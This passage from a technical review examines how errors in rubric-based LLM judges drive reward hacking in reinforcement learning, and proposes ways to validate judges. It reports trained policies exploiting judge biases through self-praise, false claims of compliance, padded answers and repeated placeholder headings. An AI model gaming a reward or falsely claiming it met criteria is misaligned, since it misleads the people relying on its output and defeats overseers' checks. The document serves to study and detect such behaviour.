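The starting policy also matters. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training from one starting policy raised acceptance but lowered correctness, while training from another raised both. Both policies produced some undeserved passes at the start. Real models also share weights across prompts, so a shortcut learned on one prompt can carry over to others. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), this sharing can suppress or amplify reward hacking. All these experiments used checkers on tasks with right and wrong answers, so they support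 the mechanism but can't show how often it occurs with rubrics.

### Adding one known bias to a judge

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which errors did the harm. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a single bias and left everything else alone. (Their first author is not the Wang of RLBFF.) One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored responses by the rubric. A second copy looked only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the policy received a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found one:

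$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\, b$$

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical prompts, with four kinds of bonus in each domain, and also without any bonus. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. They date the onset of hacking to the step at which the feature had become common in high-scoring responses and the full reward had pulled away from the rubric score. Each policy then took a test in its own domain, IFBench for instruction-following and HealthBench for medicine:

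| Domain | What earned the bonus | Onset of hacking (step) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Starting policy | – | 31.7 |
| | No bonus | – | 33.3 |
| | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| | A three-part format | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Starting policy | – | 42.8 |
| | No bonus | – | 47.4 |
| | Warm tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Certain phrases | 91 | 44.4 |
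| | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

This experiment is the best causal evidence that a judge's bias can make a policy worse. The rubric judge was the same throughout, and every policy that exploited a bonus did worse than the policy trained without one. Four of those six policies ended up worse than the model they started from. Each setting had only one training run, and a half-point bonus is larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so the size of the damage may be different with ordinary judges.

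Hacking tended to start later when the feature was less associated with success early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps. Where the ratio was about 1, hacking began within roughly 120 steps. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and 0.57, meaning that responses with self-praise were less likely to be good, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus. Across the six settings, the rank correlation between the ratio and the onset is −0.83. Self-praise did the most damage in both domains despite its late onset.

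No hacking appeared in the two remaining settings, which rewarded a warm tone on instruction-following prompts and a special format on medical prompts, probably because the policy rarely wrote such responses and so seldom received the bonus. The same flaw in a judge can therefore be harmless for one set of prompts and serious for another, although a bias test on fixed responses would give the same result for both.

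On WritingBench, a general test of writing, all six policies that exploited a bonus scored below the policy trained in the same domain without one, though two only barely. On Arena-Hard, another general test, three of the six scored higher than their counterparts trained without a bonus. One of these, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself, scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without a bonus. The language model that grades Arena-Hard may share some of the biased judge's preferences.

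### Rubric Dropout: the gap between two judges over time

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the same kind of medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses to prompts outside the training data. The medical prompts were the hard subset of HealthBench, and the science prompts were 368 questions from ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics.

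For the 8B medical policy, both scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In science, Sonnet's score dropped about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this rise and fall, called overoptimization, for conventional reward models in 2023.

By step 600 in the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the criteria and Sonnet 48.7%. On 41.5% of all criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected; the reverse happened on only 2.5%. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's errors before training were fewer and more balanced, with 10.3% wrongly accepted and 6.8% wrongly rejected. The policies, prompts and reference judges differ, so the difference from the medical run, though very large, doesn't measure how much the errors grew during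 training.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from Sonnet being too strict. In the QUBRIC study, it wrongly rejected 18 of 100 verdicts that people had labelled. Yang and colleagues therefore don't interpret the size of the gap. They argue that constant strictness would lower Sonnet's whole curve but couldn't make it fall while the other rises. They are right, although a judge whose strictness varies with the style of response could still produce this pattern. The responses support their reading. Late in the science run, they consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

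Yang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All 16 responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The average effect on the comparison between responses stays the same apart from its scale, but the amount of noise depends on where a response gets its lead. If criterion $k$ contributes $w_k\delta_k$ to a response's lead over its group, and each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the variance is

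$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 0.25 each. If half the criteria are removed at random, the variance of the lead is 0.25 for the first response and 0.06 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a response that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

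For the 8B policies, these are the average scores from Sonnet over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline without preventing it. Even with half of them removed, the science policy fell 16 points from its peak. The 2-point gain in medicine could be chance, because Yang and colleagues ran one 4B medical setting twice and got late averages of 26.2 and 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance. The variation between the medical runs also weakens their case for a refinement that removes similar criteria together. The refinement beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in the pair of 4B medical runs they compare, but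 trailed it by 1.1 points in the earlier pair.

Every policy in this table had the same judge, with the same benchmark accuracy. Changing how the reward used the judge's verdicts moved the result by as much as 7 points, so the judge's accuracy score alone can't determine the outcome.

Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses receive different verdicts. It gave the lowest late average of any medical run, 27.0, and the most undeserved credit, although its weighting should strengthen the training signal if greater reward variance improves training. They ran only a simplified version of POW3R, and only once, but the result fits the earlier finding that larger score differences help only when they reflect real differences in quality. A criterion that the policy is learning to game will also produce varied verdicts, so POW3R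 would give it more weight.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Better verdicts can't correct for something the rubric never mentions. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel made the comparison once with the rubrics and once without them. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

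| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong or padded. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, since they didn't train another policy with rebalanced rubrics.

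A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating GPT-5.4 gave without a rubric fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Initial agreement also ranked the judges correctly here. But all four trained policies did worse than the model they started from, and an agreement test can't detect this because it takes the rubric as given.

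### Are rubric-free judges a fair arbiter?

These results count against the trained policies only if the panel's judgment without a rubric is a good measure of quality, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Even without a rubric, the judges had general instructions to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a response listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That contrast almost exactly matches how training changed the policy, so some of the preference for the untrained model came from the instructions.

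The scale for factual correctness has a similar problem because it counts errors. One or two wrong claims earn a 5, and five or more earn a 1. A response three times as long will usually contain more errors even if each claim is just as likely to be true. As the policy came to include more of what the rubrics asked for, its number of incorrect claims tended to rise (correlation 0.20), but the share of its claims that were incorrect showed almost no relation (−0.01). The lower rating may therefore reflect length more than a higher error rate. Counting errors is still defensible, since a patient who reads the whole answer sees more false statements, but the results for conciseness and correctness are not independent.

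Language models that compare responses often prefer the longer one, but this panel preferred the shorter, which makes its judgment more credible. All three members favoured the untrained model, each on 68% to 73% of prompts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because they tend to make the same mistakes and had the same instructions.

The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where the physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. The policy's score on those rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.31. When the panel graded without the rubrics, its overall rating fell by only 0.24, and it preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a clear majority. This supports the idea that more balanced rubrics reduce the disagreement, although the prompts also differed.

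The trained medical policy wrote longer, more complete answers with more false claims. Whether they were worse overall depends on how much a reader values completeness over brevity, and the panel's instructions already leaned towards brevity. Mahmoud and colleagues used human experts only to check verdicts on single criteria for other models' responses. They didn't ask physicians to compare whole answers from the trained and untrained policies.

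## What a better-validated test would measure

A judge can reach the right verdict for a reason that a policy could exploit, and an accuracy score still counts that verdict as correct. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the reason as well as the verdict in *R-Align*, then checked both scores against trained policies. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze. One response sympathizes and gives advice in a bulleted list, and the other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic response, but only because bullets are easy to scan. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write bullets instead of showing sympathy.

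Lai and colleagues use the term label accuracy for preference accuracy. The F-Score gives credit only when the judge's rationale is right too, meaning that it names the decisive difference described in a reference rationale. (It is unrelated to the F1 scores in earlier sections.) If S is the share of correct verdicts with a wrong rationale, then

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - S)$$

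Two judges with similar label accuracy can have different F-Scores. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B had a label accuracy of 74.7% and Qwen3-14B had 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a wrong rationale, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so their F-Scores were 30.6 and 44.5. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with PPO using each judge. The training reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on eight tests kept rising with Qwen3-14B as the judge and fell with RRM-32B.

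They also trained new judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two ways, rewarding either correct verdicts alone or correct verdicts with correct rationales. The judge scores below are for HelpSteer3, and IFBench is the one policy test devoted to explicit instructions:

| Judge | Label accuracy (%) | F-Score | Policy average | Policy on IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 53.9 | 32.0 |
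| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 | 35.0 |
| 8B, verdicts rewarded | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 | 30.3 |
| 8B, verdicts and rationales rewarded | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 29.6 |
| 14B, verdicts rewarded | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 31.6 |
| 14B, verdicts and rationales rewarded | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 31.6 |

Rewarding judges for their rationales improved the policy average by about two points at both sizes, although label accuracy barely changed. This is better evidence than a correlation because the judges in each comparison started from the same model and trained on the same examples. But the judges rewarded for rationales had extra help, because a stronger model wrote the rationales they learned to match.

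### Seven judges and one grader of rationales

These are the Pearson correlations between judge scores and the policy average. The two right-hand columns leave out RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Label accuracy | F-Score | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

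Lai and colleagues don't state how many judges the correlations cover, but it was almost certainly seven: the six in the previous table and RRM-32B. If RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8, the published scores for these seven reproduce five of the six correlations, and the sixth, for F-Score on RewardBench 2, comes out at 0.89. Label accuracy predicts poorly mostly because of RRM-32B. Without that judge, label accuracy predicts reasonably well, though the F-Score still predicts better on all three benchmarks.

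To see how uncertain such correlations are, statisticians convert $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges, and converting the two limits back gives a 95% interval for the correlation:

| Judges | Observed correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.947 (F-Score, HelpSteer3) | 0.68 to 0.99 |
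| 7 | 0.366 (label accuracy, HelpSteer3) | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.9 across six judges is compatible with a fairly weak underlying relation. With 17 judges, the number in RewardBench 2's PPO study, a correlation of 0.5 is barely distinguishable from zero. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share an outcome, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the gap between F-Score and label accuracy on HelpSteer3. These calculations treat the judges as independent, but six of the seven descend from two Qwen3 models, so the real uncertainty is greater.

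The F-Score did not reliably predict small differences. Rewarding verdicts alone lowered the 14B judge's F-Score from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better. The F-Score predicted policies' average performance, but not their performance on IFBench, which tests explicit instructions and is therefore the result most relevant to criterion-following. Across the six judges in the table, the correlation between F-Score and the policy's IFBench score is −0.36, though six judges are too few for this to be evidence that a higher F-Score does harm.

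Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference rationales and decided whether each judge's rationale matched them. It based the HelpSteer3 rationales on human annotators' comments, but for the other two benchmarks it was given only the preference labels and generated explanations for them. When Gemini-3-Pro judged the PPE pairs itself, it agreed with just 62.7% of the labels, so more than a third of its reference rationales there probably support labels that contradict its own judgments. People checked 53 of its decisions about whether rationales matched, all on Qwen3-14B's judgments of HelpSteer3 pairs, and its F1 score against their decisions was 0.90.

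R-Align's judges also had to work out what made one response better, whereas a criterion-following benchmark supplies the criterion. Benchmark builders could adapt R-Align's approach by asking the judge to cite the passage that meets or breaks the criterion. For the bread question, a judge that marks response B as failing "uses no technical terms" would get credit only if it cited a phrase such as "gluten network". This would catch a judge that rejected B for its length, although a judge could still reach its verdict in some other way and then cite the right passage.

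### Sixteen ways to build the same benchmark

The choice of responses can matter as much as the scoring rule. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) built 16 versions of a mathematics benchmark from the same 500 problems. They tested 14 reward models on each version to see which one best predicted how well a reward model holds up as selection gets stronger.

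To measure this directly, they sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose from larger and larger subsets. They fitted one curve to the results of choosing with the reward model, $g$, and one for the true standard, $f$. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves as a share of the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

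The variable $x$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from the policy's usual ones, and $k$ is its largest value. At $\gamma = 0$, the reward model is as good as the true standard. Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 reward-model scores per model, while a benchmark with six solutions per problem takes about 3,000. The table gives the squared correlation between $\gamma$ and the benchmark score for five of the versions, with one of the two policies that Kim and colleagues used:

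| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Squared correlation with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.41 |
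| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.89 |

The version in the top row follows the original RewardBench, where the correct solutions were much shorter than the incorrect ones, so a reward model could score well or badly because of length alone. Using several models' solutions worked better than RM-Bench's method of restyling one solution. Consistent with this, Wen, Lou and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed labelling budget, adding responses to each prompt improves a benchmark more than adding prompts. A criterion-following benchmark should therefore include several responses per prompt, with similar lengths and styles on both sides of each criterion.

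Kim and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using ten reward models for one starting policy and nine for the other. The degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$, predicted the results well, with squared correlations above 0.7. But the benchmark versions that best matched $\gamma$ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One that matched it closely had a squared correlation of 0.74 with PPO results, while the best predictor exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with ten reward models the 95% intervals for the two correlations (before squaring) overlap widely, running from about 0.50 to 0.97 and from 0.66 to 0.98.

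These experiments used problems with known answers, where benchmarks may predict training results more easily. *PRIME* (2026) tests models that check worked solutions in mathematics and engineering. Their benchmark accuracy had a squared correlation of 0.94 with the performance of policies of one size trained with these models as the reward, and 0.92 for policies of another size. It is harder to label whether an explanation suits a beginner, and a rubric for that is more likely to be incomplete.

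### Agreement on the policy's own responses, early and late

The experiments so far suggest that a test of a judge should measure five things. One is how well the judge agrees with independent graders about which criteria a response meets, on responses from the policy it will train. The developer samples that policy's responses to the training prompts, has the graders mark each criterion, and calculates the judge's macro-F1 against their marks.

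*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did something similar at scale for questions with known answers. It recorded the correctness of all 25,600 responses from a small policy during each training run, then compared two judges built on the same model. The new judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary one. This error is the average gap between the probability a judge gives and the share of responses that are correct. For open-ended criteria, graders would have to supply the labels, so a few hundred responses are more realistic.

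The developer needs to measure the judge again on responses from late in training. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a criterion such as factual accuracy becomes a different test once most responses are correct, even if its wording stays the same. The survey proposes tracking how consistently a judge applies the rubric over training, using human labels or a fixed strong judge as the reference.

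But a developer choosing a judge has no late responses yet. Best-of-n can provide a substitute. The developer samples, say, 256 responses to each prompt and has graders mark only the judge's favourite, $\hat{y}$. The judge's overrating of its favourites is

$$\text{overrating} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[r(x_i,\hat{y}_i) - r^*(x_i,\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts, $r$ is the judge's rubric score and $r^*$ is the score from the graders' verdicts. If the overrating is much larger for the favourites than for randomly chosen responses, stronger optimization is already finding the judge's mistakes. An average over all responses can miss this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the same objection to comparing average rewards, since errors among the highest-scoring responses affect the policy most.

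But selection can't reveal a trick that never appears in the starting policy's responses. Benchmark builders could cover some of these tricks by collecting responses from past training runs, including failed ones. The collection would include the false claims of compliance that Liu and Wang found and the repeated headings from Yang and colleagues' late science run. Builders could then test every candidate judge on the same examples.

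### Differences between scores, compared with the judge's noise

The judge's scores also need to differ between responses to the same prompt by more than its own noise. To estimate the noise, the developer has the judge score each response several times, with small changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as a different order of criteria. The stable share of the spread is

$$\text{stable share} = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + e^2}$$

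where $b^2$ is the variance between responses to the same prompt after removing the noise, and $e^2$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same response. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a judge whose scores for different responses have a standard deviation of 0.03 has a stable share of 90%. At 0.01, the share is 50%, and half of what GRPO amplifies is noise.

Stable differences can still be consistently wrong, so the developer also needs the within-prompt correlation between the judge's scores and the graders', as in Landesberg's audit. This correlation is undefined when the judge gives every response to a prompt the same score, and the test should report how often that happens.

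RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) already tests the size of score differences. It has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." On these, a judge gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for leaving a larger gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct ones. A rubric version could apply the same test to responses that meet the same criteria in different words.

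The two measurements need to stay separate because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. *EvoRS* (2026), a system that revises its own reward during training, separately checks whether the reward favours the intended behaviour on the policy's responses and whether it can keep giving a useful signal.

### Patterns of error, weak areas and missing criteria

Overall agreement hides false positives that a policy can learn to produce. A developer can test for a suspected pattern by adding it to responses that fail a criterion and counting how many more of them the judge accepts:

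$$\Delta_p = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{failing response with pattern } p) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{same response without it})$$

For the bread question, the developer might append "This explanation uses no technical terms" to response B, which still contains jargon. If a judge accepted 5% of such responses before the addition and 45% after it, $\Delta_p$ would be 0.40. Other patterns to test include self-praise, other claims of compliance, and the patterns that Mahmoud and colleagues found, which were partly met criteria, implied content and loose matches. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited only the biases that the policies' early responses happened to trigger, so the developer should also report how often the starting policy produces each pattern.

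Frick and colleagues' result with DPO suggests reporting a judge's accuracy in its weakest area as well as its average accuracy. For criterion-following, the areas could be kinds of criteria, such as tone, factual content, format and things to avoid. But the lowest of several scores is misleadingly low when each area has few items. If a judge is 80% accurate on each of ten kinds of criteria and the benchmark has 50 items of each kind, its lowest score would average about 71% by chance alone. With 500 items of each kind, it would average about 77%. A benchmark that reports a worst area therefore needs several hundred items in each area.

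None of these measurements would detect a criterion that the rubric lacks. Rubric coverage is the share of an expert's criteria, by weight, that the rubric includes:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} w_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the expert's criteria, and $M$ is the set that the rubric also contains. Since experts forget things too, people should also compare whole responses without seeing the rubric. The developer then computes the rubric scores from the graders' verdicts instead of the judge's, so that any disagreement comes from the rubric, and counts how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. Some pairs should compare responses from early and late in training, because the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found develops during training.

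### A proposed validation experiment

Nobody knows how to weight these measurements, or whether any of them predicts training results better than plain accuracy. The experiment proposed below is meant to answer both questions.

The researchers would score about 30 judges on every measurement and publish the scores before any training starts. Thirty judges would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The judges should come from many model families, because ten variants of one model provide much less information than ten independent judges. Most should be good enough that a developer would consider using them, since a few broken judges would inflate the correlation.

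Researchers would use each judge to train the same starting policy with the same prompts, rubrics, algorithm and number of updates, without tuning the settings for individual judges. They would save checkpoints at fixed intervals. They would also record how closely each judge is related to the policy, because this had a large effect in the RewardBench 2 study.

The test would use each judge to train several policies with different random seeds, because variation between runs weakens the observed correlation. If that variation is as large as the real differences between judges, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57 with one run per judge and 0.69 with the average of three. Razin and colleagues ran each of their settings three times. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) did the same in a study of image editing, where the gain on one test was 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.06 between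 runs. This suggests that the one judge helps, but the differences between several good judges may be no larger than 0.06.

People with relevant expertise would grade the trained policies' responses, and the policies would also take exams with known answers. No model that labelled the benchmark or supplied the reward should grade the responses. The researchers would report the correlation between judges' benchmark scores and policy quality with its confidence interval, how many judges made the policy worse than it was before training, and how much quality a developer would lose by choosing the judge with the highest benchmark score instead of the one that produces the best policy.

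The experiment also needs contrasting principles, because a judge can train a better policy while ignoring the principle it receives. Each judge would therefore train one set of policies under a principle such as "Explain without technical terms" and another under "Use precise technical terms". Human graders would then mark whether each response avoids jargon. The steering effect is

$$\text{steering} = m(\pi_{\text{plain}}) - m(\pi_{\text{technical}})$$

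where $m$ is the share of a policy's responses that avoid jargon. Suppose one judge's policies avoid it in 90% and 20% of their responses, and another's in 60% and 55%. The steering effects are 0.70 and 0.05, even if both judges improved the general quality of the policy by the same amount. Criterion-following scores ought to predict steering better than they predict general quality. If they don't, the benchmark isn't measuring what its name suggests. SALMON compared policies in this way, but with only one judge.

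### Would criterion-following add anything to a general score?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a criterion-following benchmark is worth running. Capable judges tend to do well on every benchmark, so a general score might have predicted the same results. The relevant quantity is the partial correlation, which measures how well the criterion-following score $c$ predicts policy quality $y$ among judges with the same general score $g$:

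$$r_{yc \cdot g} = \frac{r_{yc} - r_{yg}\,r_{cg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yg}^2)(1-r_{cg}^2)}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.6 with policy quality. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, the second benchmark's partial correlation with policy quality, controlling for the first, is only 0.17, so it adds almost nothing. If the benchmarks' correlation with each other is 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.55. With 17 judges, the 95% interval for that 0.55 would be about 0.07 to 0.82. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 reliably would take about 86 judges, far more than anyone has used to train policies.

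No study so far has tested this for criterion-following with enough judges. Ma et al. and IF-RewardBench compared their benchmarks with others one at a time, which shows which benchmark had the higher correlation but not whether using both would be better. But only the general benchmarks correctly ranked RLBFF's one comparable pair of judges.

R-Align's scores allow a rough version of this calculation for rationales. On HelpSteer3, label accuracy alone explains 13% of the variance in the policy averages, and adding the F-Score raises this to 91%. With seven judges, adding random numbers instead would raise it to about 31% on average, so the improvement looks real. But the result depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B, and it concerns general quality rather than criterion-following.

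There is some reason to expect specialized tests to add information. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models built around one organization's policies aren't comparable with one another, which casts doubt on general benchmarks. He also tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on hard pairs of translations. It judged English-to-Chinese translations better than GPT-4o did (86% against 80%) but Chinese-to-English translations much worse (59% against 77%), a difference that a general score would not have revealed. By the same logic, a developer may learn little about a judge's performance on their own principles from a criterion-following benchmark built on someone else's.

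### The cost of a benchmark and of a short training run

The proposed experiment would take a lot of compute. Thirty judges, two principles and three seeds make 180 training runs. If each run took 864 node-hours, as RLBFF's main policy run did, the experiment would need about 155,000 node-hours. A smaller policy would need much less compute, but the result might not transfer to larger policies.

Frick and colleagues call full training the gold standard for evaluating reward models but consider it prohibitively expensive. That is true for ranking a hundred reward models, but a developer with three candidates could train a policy with each for a tenth of the planned updates, using about a third of the compute of one full run. This tests the actual judge, rubrics, prompts and policy together, and it doesn't require a validated benchmark. Xie and colleagues also conclude that developers should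 choose a judge by the quality of the policy it trains.

A short run may end before the problems begin. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an image model trained to show people wearing chosen clothes, with a rubric as the reward. The reward was still 0.044 above its starting value at step 60 but finished 0.160 below it. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy's rubric score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 after 25 steps and fell to 0.629 by step 45. A 50-step trial would also have missed the self-praise that Wang, Hao and colleagues' policies learned late in training. Testing whether the judge rewards self-praise would have found the bias immediately.

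A third approach, *PoEM* (2026), approximates the policy a new reward model would produce by combining existing policies trained with other reward models. Using five policies trained with smaller reward models from the same family, it reproduced the full reward gain from training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On 325 of 347 prompts, its prediction was closer to the actual policy than a second training run with the same reward model was. But it depends on having policies from similar reward models. Reward models from other groups explained 55% of the within-prompt variance in the target model's scores, compared with 87% for models from the same family. PoEM also predicts only how the policy behaves, so someone still has to grade the responses.

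For a single project, the sensible procedure that takes the fewest resources is probably to use benchmarks only to remove weak judges, then test the rest on the policy's own responses. These would include the responses each judge scores highest in best-of-n sampling and responses with the suspected error patterns. The developer can then try two or three finalists in short training runs. During the full run, the developer should keep grading responses independently, as Yang and colleagues did every 20 steps, because a short trial can't rule out a late decline.
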